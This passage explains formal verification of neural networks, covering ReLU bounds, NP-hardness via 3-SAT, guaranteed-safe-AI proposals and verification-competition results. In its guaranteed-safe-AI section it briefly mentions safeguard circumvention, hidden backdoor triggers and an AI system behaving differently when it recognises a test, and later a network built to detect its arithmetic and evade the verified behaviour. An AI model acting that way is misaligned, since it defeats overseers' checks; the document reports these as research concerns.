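Bounds made of straight lines avoid this loss because they keep x and y in the formulas, but they lose precision at any ReLU that can be either on or off. If z lies between −1 and 1, a straight line that stays above ReLU(z) must be at least ½ at z = 0, where the true value is 0. If z lies between −2 and 2, the line must be at least 1 there. Loose limits in one layer therefore make the lines in the next layer looser.

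Verifiers of ordinary software also accept such losses, which according to Urban and Miné lead to false alarms that someone must check by other means. Still, the tool Astrée checks aircraft software with a few million lines of code and raises very few false alarms. Its designers tailored its approximations to the kinds of error it is meant to detect. Such tailoring is harder for a trained network, because nobody chose its weights for a particular purpose.

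A verifier can tighten its bounds by treating a ReLU's on and off cases separately. But doing this for all n uncertain ReLUs gives 2ⁿ on/off patterns to check.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

Katz and colleagues proved that no method can quickly prove properties of every ReLU network unless P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

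The standard example is 3-SAT. A formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three parts, and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this one:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

To turn it into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not x" becomes 1 − x, and the clause "a or b or c" becomes

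1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This is 0 if all three are 0. If at least one of them is 1, the ReLU outputs zero and the clause's value is exactly 1, however many of the others are also 1. Substituting 1 − x for "not x" gives the values of the three clauses:

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

y₂ = 1 − ReLU(a − b + c − 1)

y₃ = 1 − ReLU(b − c − d)

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which mean nothing in the puzzle. The tent function T deals with these, since on this range it is zero only at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The complete network is

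g = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ − T(a) − T(b) − T(c) − T(d)

| a, b, c, d | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Sum of the T terms | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The choice in the top row satisfies the formula. Changing d to false breaks the last clause, because b is true and c and d are both false. With every input at ½, all three clauses appear to be satisfied, but the tent terms reduce the output to 1.

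No clause can exceed 1 and no tent term can be negative, so g is never more than 3. It reaches 3 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "g is always below 3" is therefore true exactly when the formula has no solution. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with 2n + m ReLUs, which takes hardly any time to write down. If a verifier were fast on every network, it could quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and therefore every problem in NP.

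Katz and colleagues had a different way of excluding the values in between, and Sälzer and Lange found that it doesn't work. For a small number ε, it computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. This was supposed to force x to be within ε of 0 or 1, but the result is also 0 for x = 2ε or x = ½. The mistake matters for a formula that contains all eight possible clauses on a, b and c. Every choice of true and false breaks one of the eight, so the formula has no solution. With all inputs at ½, however, each clause adds up to 1½ and counts as satisfied, so the original network would report a solution. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof with a term that equals −T(x) between 0 and 1, so the theorem holds.

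They also showed that verification is NP-hard even for simpler networks with a single hidden layer and one output, as in the example. For deeper networks, it remains NP-hard even if all the weights and constants come from a set of three numbers, one negative, one zero and one positive. A fixed limit on the number of ReLUs does help, since the number of patterns then can't grow with the rest of the network.

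### Checking an answer

A computer can check a proposed counterexample just by running the network on it and looking at the output. The annual competition for network verifiers relies on this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that when two tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that reports a violation. The organisers then run that tool's counterexample through the network. Rounding can make very close cases unclear, so if a counterexample missed the required output by at most 0.0001, they did not penalise the tool, but they also did not count the counterexample as refuting another tool's proof.

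This quick check nearly shows that the problem is in NP, but every counterexample might have too many digits to write down in a reasonable time. Sälzer and Lange noticed that the 2017 proof had not ruled this out, and they used the on/off patterns to do so. Any counterexample has some pattern, and linear programming can find a counterexample with the same pattern and few enough digits.

No comparable shortcut is known for properties that are true. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* shows that proving that no violation exists is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete. If every true property of a ReLU network had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most experts doubt. To prove a property, a verifier has to rule out every pattern, individually or in groups, whereas it may find a violation with one lucky guess.

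These results concern only the worst case. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, which is not what engineers train networks to do. NP-completeness implies that every method is slow on some networks (unless P = NP), but a method could still be fast on nearly all the networks that engineers use. Katz and colleagues expected their program to perform poorly in the worst case but reasonably well in practice. On the collision-avoidance networks, it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, and it proved several properties despite the 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns.

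### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness also does not determine how slow the worst case is. If P and NP differ, the worst-case time must grow faster than any polynomial, but both 2ⁿ and 2^√n meet that condition. For n = 300, the first is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ and the second about 160,000.

To get more specific results, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. It implies a similar bound for formulas with at most k clauses per variable, if k is large enough. The construction above turns these formulas into networks with at most (2 + k)n ReLUs. Under the hypothesis, every complete verifier would therefore need time exponential in the number of ReLUs on some networks, and no method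 could improve on checking every pattern by more than a constant factor in the exponent.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved the hypothesis false. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that is polynomial in the formula's size times

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

where O stands for a constant factor. For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than cn for any constant c, however small. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms also count a formula's solutions, and both results come with proofs checked by the program Lean.

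Verifying ReLU networks is still NP-complete, because the proof of that didn't use the hypothesis. P versus NP is also still open, as Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). But the exponential lower bound for verifiers is no longer supported, and neither are many bounds for other problems. For example, the hypothesis implied that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a graph of n points would take time exponential in n.

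The bound may still be true without this support. The new algorithm does not directly give a faster verifier, because translating a ReLU network into a 3-SAT formula requires variables for the digits of the network's weights and sums. The formula would have far more variables than the network has ReLUs, which could cancel the speedup. So whether a complete verifier can avoid exponential time in the number of ReLUs seems to be an open question again.

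The discovery gives engineers no reason to expect faster proofs. If the constant factor were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about 970,000 instead of 1,000,000. But Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the actual algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

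Practical SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which records the reason for each contradiction so that the solver can avoid similar dead ends. HySAT, the solver inside NeVer, also does this. Some researchers have discussed whether a version of the new algorithm could help solve SAT problems in practice, but Fortnow predicts that it "will never beat" clause learning.

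## Why is it hard to state what should be proved?

Even an infinitely fast verifier would need a property to check. For an ordinary program, engineers can often write down everything the program must do. A sorting program is correct if, for every possible list, its output contains the same numbers as its input and no number is larger than the one after it.

Nobody can do the same for a camera system that has to recognise pedestrians. Its input is an array of pixel brightnesses, and no known formula picks out the arrays that show a pedestrian. Engineers train a network for this task because they have only pictures that people have labelled.

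The early proofs mostly avoided this problem because Pulina and Tacchella had a simulator for the robot arm and Zakrzewski had a look-up table or simulation for the fuel gauge.

### Foresight and simulations

In the 1993 article that MIRI quotes, John Fox argued that a formal guarantee can only be as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards the system will meet in use. This is difficult even in a closed system, where designers can in principle know everything that affects performance. But Fox thought that all real systems are open to some degree, because nobody can monitor their surroundings completely and unpredictable events will occur. If a team specifies only how a car must respond to people who are walking, running or cycling, the guarantee doesn't cover someone lying in the road.

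Verified software can also fail because a hardware fault corrupts its data, a user makes a mistake, or a sensor sends something unexpected. Fox pointed out that hazard analysis, testing and fault-tolerant design, like proofs, rely on designers to predict the circumstances of use, so his argument is no reason to prefer testing to proof.

Zakrzewski acknowledged this kind of limit in his own work. His bounds for the fuel gauge apply to a real aircraft only if his simulation of the tank is accurate, the sensor noise stays within the assumed limits, and the true state of the tank lies within the range the grid covers. If the simulated tank has slightly the wrong shape, the network learns the same error, and the error won't show up in the proof because the proof uses the same simulation.

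Zakrzewski suggested that engineers who doubt the simulation widen the noise limits until they cover any difference between simulated and real sensor readings, but this weakens the guarantee. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 4 kilograms per unit of sensor reading, raising the noise limit from 1 unit to 3 adds 8 kilograms to the guaranteed error bound. Engineers would still need measurements from real tanks to show that 3 units are enough, and wider limits don't help if the simulation gets the fuel mass wrong. Zakrzewski accepted that certifying the network might require certifying the simulation and the physical sensors too.

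### Safety criteria and networks that learn in flight

Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to set out what a complete safety argument would have to show. They noted that safety-critical industries typically used neural networks only in advisory roles, because nobody had produced a convincing argument for giving them more control.

Their criteria require a network to compute the intended function, or at least a part of it for which engineers have identified and dealt with all the hazards. The network must behave predictably and never produce a hazardous output, and further learning must never make a correct answer wrong. In some applications, the network must also tolerate faulty inputs.

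Kurd and Kelly define a faulty input as one outside a specified set, and a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function. Someone therefore has to supply these sets. For a robot arm, the set of safe outputs could be a range of positions. But a pedestrian detector has only two outputs, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and which one is hazardous depends on what the picture shows.

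They also accepted that engineers might have to restrict a network to make a safety argument possible, for example by letting it learn only during development. This restriction would have ruled out part of NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, in which a network was supposed to keep learning in flight to compensate for damage such as a stuck rudder.

Mackall, Nelson and Schumann (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, describe how to check the system's other network, whose weights stay fixed after training. Engineers can compare its outputs with valid ranges, look for unexpected jumps between training points, and confirm that loading the weights into the aircraft did not change them. The report does not comprehensively cover networks that learn in flight, because NASA was still looking for ways to verify them.

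A proof applies only to the weights it covers, and a network that learns in flight changes its weights. Suppose a controller computes a correction w·x, with x between 0 and 1. While w is 2, the correction never exceeds 2. If the network raises w to 2.5 after the rudder sticks, the old proof is still valid for w = 2, but the aircraft no longer uses that weight. Engineers could prove a limit of 3 for every w up to 3, and stop the learning procedure from raising w above 3. That would limit the size of the correction but not show that the correction is right. The right correction depends on what has broken, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, which is why the network learns in flight.

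Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, offered a monitor instead of a proof. Their tool draws a band around a learning network's output that should contain the true value with 95% probability if the errors are normally distributed. They tested it on a simulated F-15. Without damage, the band widened when the pilot gave a command and narrowed again as the network adapted. When a control surface got stuck, the band became much wider, and in the run closest to instability the network's output also oscillated widely. The band could warn a pilot that the network is not adapting well, but it does not guarantee that the network's correction is safe.

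### Properties that people can write down

Because researchers could not specify the whole task, they proved narrower properties. The simplest is an output range, such as the limits NeVer proved for the robot arm's position. An output within the range can still be wrong, and the arm network stayed within its proved range even where its prediction was off by more than 0.3 m. A pedestrian detector that ends in a sigmoid always outputs a value between 0 and 1, so engineers would learn nothing from proving that range.

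Monotonicity is more informative. A network is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature, with all others fixed, never lowers the output. A lender might require this of the number of late payments and the predicted risk. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope of the output with respect to feature i is

v₁w₁ᵢφ′(z₁) + … + vₘwₘᵢφ′(zₘ)

where zⱼ is the weighted sum in neuron j, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The sigmoid's slope is always positive, so the network is monotonic if none of the products vⱼwⱼᵢ is negative. A program can check this just by reading the weights. If some of the products are negative, the network may still be monotonic, but the program has to bound the whole sum over the input range.

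If the doctors had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, checking this property would have exposed the misleading pattern in the pneumonia network. But they could not have written this requirement for a pattern they had not noticed. Monotonicity also doesn't determine how much the risk should rise, so a network that gives every patient the same risk would pass the check. It is also of little use for images, because making a pixel brighter does not generally make a pedestrian more or less likely.

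In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make image networks misclassify pictures they had previously classified correctly. These altered pictures became known as adversarial examples, and they drew attention to a property that requires no definition of a pedestrian. A network is locally robust at a picture x₀ if

class(x) = class(x₀) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

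A person only has to look at x₀ and choose an ε small enough that no change to x₀ of size at most ε could make a pedestrian appear or disappear.

No useful network can have this property for every picture. Suppose ε is 1% of the brightness range. A computer can blend a photograph of a pedestrian on a road into a photograph of the same road without the pedestrian in 100 steps, none of which changes any pixel by more than ε. If the network were robust at every step, it would have to give both photographs the same answer.

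Engineers therefore check local robustness only around chosen pictures, usually from a test set. The proofs give no guarantee for the next picture the car's camera takes, because a pedestrian who moves slightly can change many pixels by far more than 1%. Local robustness also doesn't require the original answer to be right. If the network misses the pedestrian in x₀, a robustness proof shows that it also misses her in all the altered versions.

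### Proofs about a model of the world

Output ranges, monotonicity and local robustness all concern a network's outputs, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on what those outputs lead to. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that proofs about such outcomes need a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. They propose combining it with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier would prove that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bound the probability that it does not. The paper's seventeen authors include Szegedy and one of Reluplex's developers, Clark Barrett.

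They first point to the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to find, and an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. They use bridges to show what theory can achieve. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while fewer than 0.4% per decade fail now that engineers understand them better.

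Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model will have errors, and they give a simple example of how to include these in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most e at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

For a thousand steps, this is 99.9% if e is one in a million, but only 37% if e is one in a thousand. However, e has to be estimated, which would be very hard for a model of how people react to an AI system.

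In the most detailed criticism, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that people can't yet represent the relevant parts of the physical world in symbols accurately enough. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but according to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. The proofs didn't address the rest.

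He thinks the most serious threats are far harder to model than a landing. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A reader objected that the proposals Dickson criticised were narrower, such as DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a proof would need only a list of forbidden sequences, not a model of the human body. But it would not protect anyone from a pathogen missing from the list, so the protection still depends on how well whoever writes the list anticipates threats.

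Zac Hatfield-Dodds puts the objection more generally in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time working directly on the threats that concern them.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by a co-author of the proposal, answers both critics. It mainly argues that a world model can be inexact as long as it is sound, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do. For example, a model that allows any temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the real temperature is 20 or 49. The paper also rejects Dickson's choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a verifier can prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

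This is a good answer to the demand for exact simulations, but it has the same drawback as the boxes NeVer put around the sigmoid. A loose model can allow dangers that don't exist, which make the proof fail. A model that lets pedestrians move in any direction at any speed is certainly sound, but no moving car is safe in it. Limiting them to 3 metres per second would allow useful proofs, but a running child can exceed that speed. The main open question is whether the most serious threats can be modelled soundly and still tightly enough to prove anything useful.

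The 2025 reply also recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if they differ. This could work well for a car, which can usually brake, but it would do little good if the first sign of an error were the release of a dangerous virus.

Some gaps would remain even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no single verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy if the cases can be arbitrarily complex. This seems a smaller obstacle than an inaccurate model, because engineers can refuse to deploy whatever the verifier fails to certify.

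### Can AI write the models and specifications?

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope that AI systems will do much of the modelling. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to recent methods that learn a world model from data along with a measure of its error.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can turn written descriptions into formal ones. Five models each formally described nine simple games three times, including the players, the possible actions and the probabilities of their outcomes. Of the 135 results, 134 passed the checks for internal consistency, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' reference. The main error was adding structure that the reference lacked.

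Some of the mismatches may be harmless, for instance if a language model split one situation into two. The result also probably understates what AI can do, because the researchers switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning. But it shows that a world model can run without errors and still describe the wrong situation. A proof based on such a model would also be about the wrong situation.

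AI also has trouble writing specifications, even for ordinary software. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 real problems that users had reported in computer programs. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every test were still wrong for some inputs. Given a correct formal specification, Claude solved 95.1% of the problems, up from 85.0% without one. When it had to write the specification itself, its results did not improve, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour.

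One of the problems was a chart that cut off some of its data. The correct specification requires every data point to lie inside the frame and every side of the frame to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by drawing a frame a thousand times too large.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains why AI is much better suited to writing proofs than specifications. If a language model writes a faulty proof, a proof checker rejects it, and only some time is lost. No program can reject a faulty specification as reliably because, as Lahiri points out in *Intent Formalization* (2026), only the user can decide whether a specification matches what they meant.

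The British research agency ARIA funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme's original plan was to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

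Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is starting with cybersecurity, with the hope of moving on later to systems such as power grids and medical devices. Neither director presents the change as a concession to the critics, but Dickson's objection is weakest for software, because a program follows exact rules that a verifier can represent. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

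## What can verifiers prove today?

NeVer and its immediate successors could verify networks with tens of neurons. In 2026 the best verifiers proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only for changes to particular pictures. Much of this progress came from splitting a ReLU into its on and off cases only when necessary, and bounding the others with straight lines.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

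Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex gives every variable a trial value and keeps adjusting the values that break a constraint. Reluplex does the same, but it treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between 0 and 1. Reluplex has to determine whether the output can be 0.5 or more. It starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5, so it must also raise the output of one of the ReLUs, say the first, to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex changes the input, and with it x, to 0.5. The second ReLU now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, which is correct. Reluplex has found a solution, x = 0.5, without considering any on and off cases separately.

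Reluplex splits a ReLU only after correcting it five times. Each split narrows the limits on other variables, which can determine whether further ReLUs are on or off. In the experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often determined the rest. Like HySAT, Reluplex analyses contradictions, which can let it undo several splits at once.

The main test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes. They explored replacing the table with 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and computes a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

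Katz and colleagues first tried eight simple problems with a limit of four hours each. None of the four general-purpose SMT solvers solved more than two, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less, but took much longer on realistic properties.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
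| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| The same (second version) | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
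| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the original table's. Signs of the problem had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The time also depends on how wide a range of inputs a property covers. For one situation, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that changing each input by up to 0.01 never changes the advice, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

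To prove that aircraft following the advice avoid each other, engineers would also need a world model. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that included one.

### Straight lines and case splitting

Most of today's leading verifiers start from bounds instead of trial values. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes ReLUs that are always off, always on, or possibly either for the inputs being checked. The verifier replaces a ReLU with a looser, straight-edged shape only if it is in the last group.

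Suppose the input z is between −1 and 2. The ReLU's output is 0 at one end of this range and 2 at the other, and the line through these two points is never below the ReLU. A line through the origin with any slope a from 0 to 1 is never above it. So

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ⅔(z + 1)

The upper line is least accurate at z = 0, where it allows an output of ⅔ although the true output is 0. The best choice of a depends on the rest of the network. Take the ramp

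f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 2

which is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. Suppose engineers want to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1.2. Interval bounds only show that it never exceeds 2. With the upper line for the first ReLU and a lower line for the second,

f(x) ≤ ⅔(x + 1) − a(x − 1)

If a is 0 or 1, the right-hand side can still reach 2. If a is ⅔, the terms with x cancel and the bound is 4/3 for every x. The verifier α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois, uses gradient ascent to tighten its bounds through repeated small changes, much as training makes small changes that reduce a network's error.

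A bound of 4/3 is still above the limit of 1.2, so the verifier splits the first ReLU into two cases, off and on. If it is off, x is at most 0, so both ReLUs output 0 and f(x) = 0. If it is on, f(x) = x − ReLU(x − 1), which is at most 1 because ReLU(x − 1) is at least x − 1. Both cases are within the limit, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. The problem is NP-complete, so the verifier can still run out of time first.

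These calculations suit graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once, but memory then becomes a constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard programs must fit the network's weights and the coefficients of all the lines in one processor's memory. They adapt techniques for training large models to spread this data over several processors.

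The aircraft networks show how much verifiers have improved. The 2026 verification competition had 186 problems about them, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. Graphics processors can't explain all of the improvement, because nnenum proved all 139 true properties without one. Case splitting made a large difference. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses lines but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139.

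### The 2026 competition

The competition has run every year since 2020, and thirteen tools took part in 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points if its answer is wrong (Ladner et al.). The main track had 24 sets of problems, and the organisers rescaled the points on each set so that the best tool got 100. The highest possible total was therefore 2,400.

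α,β-CROWN won with 2344.0 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2278.6 and PyRAT with 1813.6. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That share may give too favourable an impression, since nearly a third of the problems concerned two tiny networks that classify sentences.

Vibecheck is largely the work of AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the programming tool Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It combines several known methods with a fast case-splitting program for graphics processors that its developers think may be new. Their group's older tool, nnenum, scored 489.3 points, partly because it entered only about half of the problem sets.

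The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets.

| Task | Parameters per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Detecting malware | 102,000–1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 905,000–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
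| Classifying pictures (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying pictures (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying pictures (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network, VGGNet16, sorts photographs into categories. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties and Vibecheck proved 16, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Each property concerns a single photograph and allows anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values to change. The competition report states how many values may change but not by how much.

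For the vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to pictures, each colour value could change by 1/255 of its range, or one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. A person would hardly notice this change. α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved, even though these networks are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16.

A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. If a change to the input is small enough to leave most ReLUs clearly on or off, a verifier needs few straight-line approximations and few splits, however many parameters the network has. Success rates also depend on which problems are chosen. The transformer set leaves out pictures that a simple straight-line method could already verify, so the success rate would have been higher on ordinary test pictures.

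No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties. Counterexamples showed that 36 of them were false, so a better verifier could have proved at most the remaining nine.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers can contain bugs. The organisers counted 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 of these, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Five tools, including Vibecheck, gave none.

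Wrong answers carry a severe penalty. NeuralSAT correctly solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence problems, which earned it 9,630 points, but it lost 12,900 for 86 wrong answers and scored zero for the set.

These counts probably miss some false proofs for which no tool found a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than any other tool. Those proofs may be correct, but hardly any of the problems have known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably have got the same result. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets.

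Rounding is another source of error. Exact fractions would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so it used rounded numbers. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

Even if a verifier accounts for its own rounding, the deployed network also rounds, and its results can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

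*No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic on the computer where they run, and then behave differently from the network in the proof. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable to this attack. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, so the attack matters mainly when a regulator has to certify a network from a supplier it does not trust.

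One remedy for bugs in verifiers is to have them write out their proofs for a separate, much simpler program to check. For the ramp, the proof would name the split on the first ReLU and give one line of arithmetic for each case:

- if the first ReLU is off, f(x) = 0 − 0 = 0
- if the first ReLU is on, f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1

A checker could confirm these lines with exact fractions, so nobody would need to trust the program that found them, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Katz and colleagues suggested checkable proofs in 2017, and the competition's organisers hope to require them eventually. The proofs could be very long, since Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for the first property in the aircraft table. They would also still describe a network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*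 (2026) addresses this rounding.

### Transformers and language models

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Its architecture is also harder to verify.

A transformer represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Components called attention heads set how much each word draws on the others. A head computes a score for every pair of words by multiplying numbers that all depend on the input, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A verifier using straight lines can only approximate the product of two uncertain numbers. Huang, Wei and colleagues developed tighter linear bounds for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, and *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) does the same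 for the conversion into weights.

Knowing that attention weights add up to 1 can help a proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a head assigns one word a weight between 0.5 and 0.7, a second word between 0.3 and 0.5, and a third between 0.2 and 0.4. These limits alone would allow the first two words to tie at 0.5. But because the weights add up to 1, and the first and third words take at least 0.5 and 0.2, the second can get at most 0.3. The first word therefore always gets the most attention.

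Zhang and colleagues applied such reasoning to the small version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in its first layer that recognise repeated words. For 60 sentences with a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that small changes to the embeddings never alter which word a head attends to most. When each number in the embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, they succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other. For the first head, they succeeded on 95% of the sentences at 0.001 and on none at 0.002.

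This is probably the most advanced complete proof about a pretrained language model so far, but it covers very little. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7% of the change needed to turn a word into its nearest neighbour. The original is therefore the only sentence the proof covers, along with slightly altered embeddings that match no text. The proof is also about where one head attends, not what the model writes.

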